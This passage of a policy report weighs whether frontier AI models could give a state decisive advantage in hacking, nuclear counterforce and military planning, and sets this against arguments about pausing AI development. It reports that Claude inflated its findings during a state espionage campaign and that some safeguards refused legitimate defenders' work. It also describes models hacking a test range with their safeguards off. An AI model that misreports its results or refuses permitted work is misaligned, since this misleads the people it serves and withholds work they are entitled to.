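Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Its builders did not plant a way in. An American security company helped them, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI gave the models only a goal. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and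 cost $168, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The network ran automatic protection software, but nobody was monitoring it. One common security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that should have been harder to reach, though they still had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but also thought the simulated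 network might be more secure than many real ones.

The most important result for the security argument against a pause is that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at this task. Its successors succeeded every time, so the whole gain came from using a better model. A pause after GPT-5.6 Sol would have prevented that gain. Nothing in the public record on targeting compares a newer model with an older one on the same job.

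The same comparison on real software and hardware gives less dramatic results. In the tests reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set models objectives against real products with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on the easy challenges and 39 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the categories are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model. A classified military network may resemble an Elite challenge more than a hard one, but nobody outside government can check.

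AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The tasks are becoming too easy to measure further progress, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. They are also self-contained exercises, so the trend cannot be used to predict how long a model would take to break into the network of a particular enemy headquarters.

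### What states have done with models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group got into a few of its targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical evidence needed to check its account.

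The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Claude's share of the labour. Like the Army's claim about 20 people replacing 2,000, it shows that fewer people could do the work, but not how many of the 30 targets the same group could have entered without Claude. The campaign was also espionage, which is different from shutting a network down. Spying can still be very valuable in war, since a stolen invasion plan may matter more than a disabled power station.

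The United States uses models for hacking too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a Financial Times report that the NSA is using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers are working at the agency to adapt it. The model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. The Decoder's summary gives no example of a network Mythos has entered, and it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

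State hackers still seem to do much of their work without a frontier model. In October, the NSA and FBI warned about Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that has helped government-linked hackers steal data from American agencies, manufacturers and hospitals (NSA, 2026). The announcement describes a combination of automated tools and manual work, and does not name any language model.

Ordinary attackers have also begun to use AI that runs by itself. The NCSC has recorded several incidents since September in which autonomous hacking tools led to intrusions and disrupted organisations' work. The attackers found simple, old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, much faster than before, but did not discover new flaws. Some of the tools are free to download, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Engadget mentions that an AI-powered hack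 took some of the British benefits ministry's online services offline for days, but gives no details.

So how much a frontier model helps an attacker depends on the target. Zero Energy suggests that a well-built network can resist one generation of models and fall to the next. The NCSC's incidents suggest that a poorly maintained network falls to tools anyone can get, so its security depends little on whether a rival pauses or continues AI development. A military headquarters should belong to the first group. Many hospitals, water companies and town councils belong to the second, and they will interest an enemy that wants to disrupt a society.

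### From a flaw to an effect on the war

In the invented war from the beginning of this report, Tarn's navy blockades Orvia's main port. Orvia's new model finds a flaw in the program that Tarn's navy uses to schedule fuel deliveries. Orvia might be able to open the port by using the flaw to disrupt those deliveries, because the blockading ships would have to go home without fuel.

Orvia first needs access to a computer that runs the program. The model may have found the flaw in a copy that Orvia's spies bought from a contractor, but the navy's own machines may not be reachable from outside. Public tests provide little evidence about this step. The Last Ones begins inside the network, and the set-up error in Zero Energy put the models further inside than AISI intended. AISI plans to test two starting positions next time, one outside the network and one inside.

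If Tarn keeps the fuel system behind an air gap, the difficulty grows, and it grows in a way that matters particularly for language models. A frontier model runs in a data centre. It broke into Zero Energy by trying something, looking at what happened and trying again, and it cannot do this on a network to which it has no connection. Someone has to carry a finished program across the gap, which must then work without further help. A smaller model might travel with it, if the machines inside could run one, but it would be a weaker model. Air gaps do fail. The Stuxnet program, which researchers discovered in 2010 and widely attribute to the United States and Israel, crossed one to damage around 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment there, and Iran kept enriching uranium. (Nuclear command systems, which states protect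 most heavily, need separate treatment.)

Once inside, Orvia's program has to stay hidden until the right day. The published evidence is weakest on this step, because none of AISI's three networks had people hunting for intruders. An automated attacker that tries thousands of things in 15 hours may be easy to detect, though it might learn to avoid detection. AISI has said it will add active defences to its tests.

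Timing is difficult even for an undetected attacker. Tarn could update the fuel program the week before Orvia's operation and accidentally remove the flaw. A better model would help, because an attacker who can find a new way in within a day doesn't have to save old ones and hope they last.

The damage also has to last. Suppose the attack wipes Tarn's fuel schedules. Tarn's quartermasters spend a day arranging fuel by telephone, go back to paper, and restore the system from backups by the end of the week. The attack may decide the war if Orvia has a relief convoy ready to sail in those few days. Otherwise, Tarn's ships refuel and resume the blockade.

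The AI companies' own danger thresholds are set well below this point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies a model as "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. That definition is sensible for a company deciding whether a release is safe, but in the terms of the security argument it describes an operational output.

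### Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukraine's networks for more than a decade, so Ukraine provides the best evidence on whether hacking can disable a country. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including Russian ones, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military relied on. Ukrainian forces used other means of communication and held Kyiv.

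The largest wartime cyberattack came in December 2023 and shut down Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator with 24 million subscribers. A senior Ukrainian security official told Reuters that the hackers had been inside its network since at least May. The company restored service in about a week. Missiles and drones have done far more lasting harm. President Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of generating capacity, about half of the previous winter's peak demand.

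Ukraine may be an unusually hard target. Its engineers had years of practice, foreign companies helped defend its networks, and the government moved important data abroad. A less prepared country could suffer more. Russia may also have limited its attacks because it expected a short war and wanted to keep the telephone system for itself.

The strongest reason to think that 2026 models change what attacks on networks can achieve is that they could allow many attacks at once. If preparing each attack takes a skilled team months, even a large state can manage only a few at a time, and the defender can send its best people to each. A model removes much of that labour. At the median cost in AISI's test, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000 in computing, less than many individual missiles cost. Repair crews who can rebuild one telephone company's network in a week could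 not rebuild 50 at the same time.

But that calculation assumes the 1,000 real networks would be as easy to reach as the simulated one and that nobody would be guarding them. Attacking so many networks also makes secrecy harder, because a defender that catches one intrusion and recognises the method can warn the other 999 organisations. And the attacker has to follow up with troops to turn a week of confusion into a military gain, and models don't shorten the time that takes.

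The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will help hostile hackers work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale without fundamentally changing their goals. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC also thinks British infrastructure is likely to suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably from Russia, China or other hostile states. Such attacks would be serious, but Ukraine has endured them. A state that needs only a short disruption, for example to blind air defences on the night of a landing, could gain more from the new models than one that hopes to force a country to surrender.

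### Attack and defence

A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also help a system's owner find them. Anthropic gave this as its reason for withholding Mythos from the public and giving it first to more than 40 companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems. It later extended the programme, called Project Glasswing, to 150 organisations in 15 countries. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and other participants found thousands of critical flaws within weeks. The test behind Warner's claim was part of the same programme, so its immediate use was to show the American government what it had to fix.

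In a two-week defensive exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for security flaws. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

Owners have an advantage over attackers because they can give the model the source code and a map of the network, and let it search without having to hide. A software company can also fix a flaw once and send the patch to all its customers. But attackers need only one opening, and many owners are slow to install patches, while some cannot install them at all. Old industrial equipment in energy and water companies is often difficult to patch. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old system they cannot maintain.

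A good model may matter more to the defender than to the attacker. Suppose Tarn's model can find 30 flaws in a program that Orvia's navy uses. If Orvia's defenders have an equally good model and find the same 30 first, they can close them all. If their model is slightly worse and finds only 25 of them, Tarn still has five ways in and needs only one. But if Orvia attacks with the slightly worse model and Tarn has repaired nothing, Orvia has 25 ways in, which is as good as 30 for most purposes. The numbers are invented, and two models may not find the same flaws, but falling slightly behind hurts a defender more than an attacker.

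The balance therefore depends on who has access to the models as well as on how capable they are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in April more than 40 organisations had Mythos, while the federal agency that helps protect American banks and power plants did not. Safeguards against misuse can also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders found that models refused their requests, and that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts who called Mythos "not uniquely good" were objecting to an order restricting foreigners' use of it. They argued that taking away the best defensive tools without a good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing.

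Defenders do not have long to use such a head start. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open models, which anyone can download, with the closed models of American companies. It found that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

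Opponents of a unilateral pause have a good defensive argument. If American models stopped improving while Chinese ones continued, Chinese hackers would eventually find flaws in American software that American defenders could not. This argument applies even if the United States has no wish to attack anyone. It is more persuasive than the claim that a better model would let one country disable another's networks, because it depends on fewer of the steps between finding a flaw and winning a conflict.

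If both sides paused development for a year and kept the models they had, defenders could catch up on fixing known flaws. Existing models have already found thousands, and people need time to write the corrections, test them and install them in hospitals and power stations that cannot simply shut down. Each new generation of models adds to that work before the last batch is finished.

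## Can AI take away an opponent's ability to strike back with nuclear weapons?

As long as its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons, a state with much better AI would still have to fear them, which would limit what it could force them to do. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have had little success forcing it to do anything its leaders strongly oppose. The strong form of the security argument against a pause therefore depends on whether AI could remove a nuclear power's second-strike capability.

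That example comes from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. They made the case in Foreign Affairs and then at length in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case on the other side. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. The article condenses his much longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so the two count as one argument.

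### How states protect a second strike

Missiles in silos are the easiest nuclear weapons to find because their positions are known. A hardened silo can survive anything except a nearly direct hit, and its owner may also fire the missile before the attacking warheads land, which strategists call launch on warning. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so leaders would have very little time to decide whether to launch.

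Submarines survive by hiding, and can stay submerged for months. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles from one hiding place to another. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no mobile launchers, partly because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Britain has only submarines.

To retaliate, a state must also be able to give the order to fire. Lalwani says the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, while the Modern War Institute at West Point estimates more than 250. They include warning satellites, radars, command aircraft and radio stations. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even killing the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which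 may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy describes Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, as designed to retaliate automatically if an attack destroys the national leadership, but Pimpale thinks it only passes the decision to officers in a bunker.

In peacetime these forces are less dispersed than they could be. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers are parked at known airfields, and most submarines are in port. An attacker who achieved complete surprise would need to find only a handful of submarines at sea.

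### Why destroying nearly everything may not be enough

Suppose a country has N launchers and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys all of them is p^N. If p is 0.99 and N is 100, that probability is about 37 per cent, so at least one launcher will probably survive. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker needs a p of about 0.9999.

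| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

The probability p covers the whole attack, from finding the launcher to destroying it before it fires. A model that finds every launcher doesn't reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy them. If a single warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a launcher in a known position, the attacker needs four warheads per launcher for a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one, or 400 warheads for 100 launchers.

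The calculation also assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which a breakthrough in detection could make false. A new sensor might have a 99 per cent chance of exposing all 100 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of exposing none. If the attack destroys every launcher the sensor exposes, each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 37 to 99 per cent. A defender would therefore worry more about a single discovery about submarines than about steady improvement in many small things. The attacker's risk also changes. If the launchers' survival is independent, a p of 0.99 leaves one survivor on average, whereas with the sensor there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 survive and fire back. The defender may also be able to protect the whole force with one trick that fools the sensor.

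Some strategists would accept an attack that left a few weapons intact. The dominant academic view is that 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90 per cent is of little use. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An attack is much more likely to succeed if a few surviving weapons are acceptable. With 100 independent launchers and a 0.99 chance of destroying each, the chance that no more than two survive is 92 per cent. However, two surviving missiles can mean more than two destroyed cities, since one missile may carry several warheads. Winter-Levy says that what counts as unacceptable damage is ultimately a political question, so no improvement in AI can settle it.

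### Finding submarines

A navy hunting submarines has tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI might help find submarines by combining signals that are too weak to be useful alone. Sonar picks up faint noise, magnetic sensors measure the disturbance from a steel hull, and radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Specialised software would do most of the processing, and a better language model would help engineers write it. The model might also search intercepted messages for clues, make underwater drones more autonomous, or contribute to research on new sensors.

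The sensors themselves are a harder problem. Pimpale reviews them and finds none decisive. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. Laser satellites can detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, but not through cloud or sea ice. Wakes are hardest to see when a submarine moves slowly at depth. Pimpale suggests detecting neutrinos, which submarine reactors emit and which pass through almost anything, but he does not know whether a practical detector is physically possible. He concludes that no country today can plausibly find all of another country's submarines.

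His argument depends on using many kinds of sensors together. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could set up a combined system of satellites, drones and other sensors in two to four years, while a new kind of submarine would take five to seven years even if AI did most of the design. The country could then find the defender's submarines before the defender replaced them. He is least sure about mass production, which depends on factory knowledge that a model cannot easily learn because nobody has written it down.

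This argument has some historical support. The United States was often good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later claimed the navy had known where all the Soviet missile submarines were. But the navy tracked submarines with seabed microphones, tapped cables and its own submarines, and Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

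Defenders also have cheaper options than building new submarines. They can change patrol routes, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep their boats near home, where warships can chase away intruders. The Modern War Institute describes drones that would imitate a submarine's signature, and notes that AI could improve such deception as much as it improves detection. Tom Stefanick, whose study both sides cite, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that this may be right if neither side gets far ahead technologically, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead.

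### Tracking mobile launchers

A mobile missile launcher on a road is much easier to see than a submarine. Militaries already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study, and they have many pictures of the launchers China displays in parades. According to Winter-Levy, AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. That could matter a great deal, because most unclassified studies assume the attacker would bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, and attackers have a limited number of warheads.

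In the search for mobile missile launchers, a language model would be most useful for connecting different kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted order for fuel and a blurred picture of a convoy. Image recognition and radar processing need other kinds of AI. Tracking the launchers mainly requires many satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. A launcher crew can hide from a satellite that passes every half hour, but not from constant observation. Pimpale writes that a constellation able to follow trucks continuously across a whole country could be built today without any advantage in AI. The United States plans to launch its first satellites of this kind in 2028. A pause in developing frontier models would do little to stop such a programme.

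The defender's countermeasures are also simple. It can build decoys, move its trucks at night, or cover a few hundred miles of road on government land with metal mesh that blocks radar and cloth that blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks it could do this within weeks or months. The attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust gas, and the defender might then use sealed tunnels or electric trucks. He argues that this would still leave the defender worse off, with an expensive force confined to known tunnels instead of a cheap one that could hide anywhere. But the launchers in those tunnels would still threaten the attacker's cities, and deterrence requires only that threat.

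### Disabling command and control

An attacker might block the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. A language model could contribute most directly here, because finding software flaws requires no new satellites or interceptors. Recent models' success in breaking into simulated networks shows that these skills are improving fast, but nobody has published a comparable test on a nuclear command system.

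Both sides doubt that hacking would be enough. States protect these networks more heavily than almost any others. They use separate systems that run different software, and some of these systems use no digital technology at all. Many are physically isolated from outside networks. An attacker would probably have to keep a hidden program inside them for a long time, and a defender who discovered it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects models such as Mythos to help an attacker confuse or delay the defender, or make it doubt its own warnings.

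A delay could still help the attacker. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit inland silos in about 10 minutes, which is too soon for the defender's leaders to respond if they need 15 minutes to assess a warning. Some of the radio links to submarines depend on large, fixed transmitters that an attacker could destroy early. In his essay, Pimpale calls this the most achievable part of a disarming strike and the part that depends least on AI. But a submarine that gets its orders a day late, or acts on written orders kept in its safe, can still destroy cities, so the attacker has to use the delay to find it.

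### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence would make an imperfect attack more acceptable. In the earlier example, with 100 launchers and a p of 0.99, suppose each launcher has one missile with one warhead, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the warheads. The chance that no warhead gets through rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. If each missile carries three warheads, it rises only to about 76 per cent.

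A surviving submarine is much harder to defend against. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Even a defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping all the warheads in a salvo of 100.

Existing defences are nowhere near this good. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. But 11 warheads would use up all 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 per cent. The attacker can also add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors.

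Pimpale's solution is to mass-produce interceptors, and he expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based one from about $70 million to $3 million. He also proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after they launch, which he estimates would cost about $20 billion. Half of that would pay for launching the interceptors, at $100 per kilogram, and half for the interceptors themselves, at $100,000 each. But he gives the current launch price as about $1,600 per kilogram, and Cold War estimates for similar interceptors come to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. At those prices, the constellation would cost between about $250 billion and $310 billion. Cheaper launches depend mostly on reusable rockets. AI can improve these rockets, but people still have to build and fly them.

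The number of interceptors may also be too low. By his own estimate, stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, because only a few are in the right place at any moment, and stopping ten missiles fired from the same spot takes 100,000. A submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles. He suggests destroying the submarine from orbit after its first launch, which would require another weapon.

Winter-Levy mentions a far higher figure, $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That covers a whole defence rather than one layer, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much Pimpale expects from automation. Winter-Levy acknowledges that AI could help predict where a missile is going and distinguish a warhead from a decoy. But it would have to learn from reliable data about decoys, and rivals can hide those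 data or stage misleading missile tests. They could also avoid missile defences altogether. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, though Pimpale considers it the least credible of the threats because nobody has confirmed that it works.

### Surprise, cost and speed

Pimpale's plan is easiest to carry out without warning in peacetime, when the rival's mobile launchers are parked in their garrisons. But he writes that missile defence makes the plan viable, and that nobody can disguise a large defence. A rival that watched 100,000 interceptors go into orbit over three to five years would have good reason to send its launchers out on the road and more submarines to sea. An attacker would therefore struggle to have both surprise and a strong missile defence.

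Pimpale recognises this tension but replies that a country could build its forces openly until its rival gave in without a fight. The rival would look for countermeasures in the meantime, but the country with better AI could answer them faster and for less money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is too expensive to sustain. If AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000, the rival has to spend ten dollars to preserve its second strike for every dollar the other country spends on interceptors.

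This is a good way to think about the problem, but Pimpale's evidence does not establish a tenfold fall in costs. He uses the accounts of two space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI reduced both to nothing, 31 to 51 per cent of their costs would remain, a two- to threefold reduction rather than a tenfold one. The remaining costs cover materials, welding, assembly and launches, along with some office work that AI could also do. Pimpale argues that parts would become cheaper as their makers automated too, and that military products involve more paperwork that could be eliminated. Both points are reasonable, but a large part of the tenfold reduction remains unproven.

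He also assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same. But in his longer essay, both the United States and China have AI that can do most programming and almost all simple office work. The lagging country would then get much of the same saving later. Its costs would stay high only if nearly all the saving came from the latest improvement in AI, or if it could not deploy its own models. It could also hang netting over a road without using AI.

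Winter-Levy compares how fast progress in AI becomes a military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. Pimpale estimates that the whole effort would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI. On his figures, the defender has the advantage at first with mobile launchers, because it can build covers faster than the attacker can launch satellites. The attacker may have the advantage at first with submarines, because new ones take so long to build. If Amodei is right that AI progress has accelerated since the summer, the software could arrive before the mid-2030s, but the satellites and interceptors would still take years. A pause of a few weeks would therefore hardly change when such a capability arrived, though a long halt by one country alone might.

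Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that although other countries can see new satellites, they may not notice when a rival suddenly gets much better at analysing data it already has. This matters especially for language models. If years of stored intercepts and images already contain the movements of an entire missile force, a better model might reveal them overnight, and the defender would not know that it had to adapt. They also say that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely. They still expect technical, political and bureaucratic obstacles to slow the attacker. Pimpale's scenario needs AI to progress only at roughly its recent pace, but it also needs one country to gain a large lead. He is unsure whether that country would be the United States or China.

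On the public evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case as long as the defender stays alert. Pimpale shows that several of the obstacles come from cost and production, which can change, rather than from the laws of physics. But the strike he describes needs cheap interceptors, a large and lasting lead, and a slow defender all at once. Much of the information that would settle the question, such as how well each navy can already track the other's submarines, is secret.

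### A weapon nobody could test

A state that thought it had this capability would have almost no way to check. It could practise finding its own submarines, or track a rival's submarine for a month, but it would not know about any it had missed. It also could not attack a few launchers as an experiment. Testing malware on the real command network would risk discovery, so an attacker would have to use a copy built from incomplete knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* states that no current simulation can capture the whole of a nuclear command system in a real crisis.

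An attacker would also need its method to be extremely reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that the method works at least 99.99 per cent of the time, it would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Even then, it would have tested the method only against the countermeasures it had seen, and a careful defender would keep its best decoys and its emergency procedures hidden until a war.

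Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, because he could find out whether the list of launchers was complete only by firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas the hackers who got wrong passwords from Claude in 2025 could check them by trying them. Pimpale reports that the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2006 that an American surprise attack on Russia would take 2,890 warheads. The submarines, bombers and missiles would have to work together on the first attempt.

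Leaders might also refuse to attack for moral and political reasons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks AI could weaken this restraint, because more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads and reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate is for targets whose exact position the attacker knows. Destroying a launcher known only to be somewhere in a valley, or a submarine somewhere in a stretch of sea, would still require bigger explosions or more of them.

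These doubts make a deliberate attack less likely but not impossible. A leader who believed war was about to begin anyway might accept odds he would reject in peacetime.

### The danger of believing in it

A defender cannot test the attacker's capability either, and it has more reason to assume the worst. If it believes that a rival's AI might find its submarines, it can build more warheads, send its launchers out on patrol, plan to fire on warning or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each of these measures protects its ability to strike back, but the last two in particular make an accidental war more likely. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) cites a warning from Winter-Levy and Lalwani that states which fear for their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack. Pimpale, who disagrees with them about much else, expects the same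 behaviour before anyone has finished building the interceptors.

False alarms show why those steps could be dangerous. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was told by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a mistake. A country that expects missiles to arrive in 10 minutes instead of 30 may launch its own before it learns that an alarm is false.

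Some of the pressure already exists. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025, and China has invested heavily in being able to launch on warning. Fear of an American first strike was reportedly one reason, though AI need not have been part of that fear. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to become more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways as they lose confidence in their ability to strike back. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests that arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines could already be making people more likely to choose war.

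Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. The Modern War Institute points out that a state that cannot tell real submarines from imitations has less reason to strike first, although it may build more weapons and spy more aggressively. A defender is safest when its rival doubts that an attack would succeed and the defender is confident of surviving one. Claims that AI will soon bring dominance undermine the defender's confidence, even if they are false, so Lalwani wants governments to be careful about saying they must race to advanced AI or be the first to build a wonder weapon.

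## Can a better model outplan an opponent or persuade its people?

A language model that planned better than any general, or that could talk a hostile population out of fighting, would give its owner an advantage without any new weapons. The evidence is much stronger for persuasion than for planning. In controlled experiments, models have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. Planning has mostly been tested with multiple-choice questions and games between models, and neither can show whether a better model would help a real military staff win a war.

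### Five jobs of a military staff

Suppose the commander of Orvia's navy wants to end Tarn's blockade. Her staff summarises the intelligence on Tarn's fleet, forecasts Tarn's next move, draws up several plans, tests them and helps her choose one. A model could do some of these jobs well and others badly.

Summarising is closest to what language models do every day. In an early trial at a Marine Corps school, volunteers from the company Scale AI gave students a model called Hermes, which could draw on military doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Jensen and Tadross (2023) report in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* that Hermes was outstanding at answering questions about an adversary's doctrine, though Tadross worked for Scale AI. The team recorded the students' questions and asked them about their experience. The article gives no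 comparison with students who planned without Hermes, so it shows that officers found uses for a model in 2023 but not whether their plans improved.

To test forecasting, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis and predict each other's next move. He scored the possible moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and hid the scores from the models. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move 66 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. But 50 points is a wide margin at the lower end of the scale, where limited sanctions score 20 and a ground advance with sustained bombardment scores 70. The models were also predicting other models rather than people. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might mask a real strike,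 but it still forecast only another threat and was annihilated on that turn.

To draw up plans, a model must respond to the current situation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a failure to do so in their own Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A planner that repeats history is of little use in a new crisis, and an opponent who knows the same history can predict its plans. League and Dawson expect models to repeat history less when given more detail about the state of the game, but they have not tested this yet.

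Models may be more useful for testing plans. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests using them to write wargame scenarios, to help human players think through an adversary's responses, and to analyse the hundreds of pages of notes that a game can produce. Models can also play the game themselves hundreds of times in a few hours. League and Dawson warn that this makes the result more precise but not more accurate, because every run has the same biases. If Orvia's staff uses the same model to write its plan and to play Tarn, it tests the plan against an opponent with the same blind spots as the plan's author.

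In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis and could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and the model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

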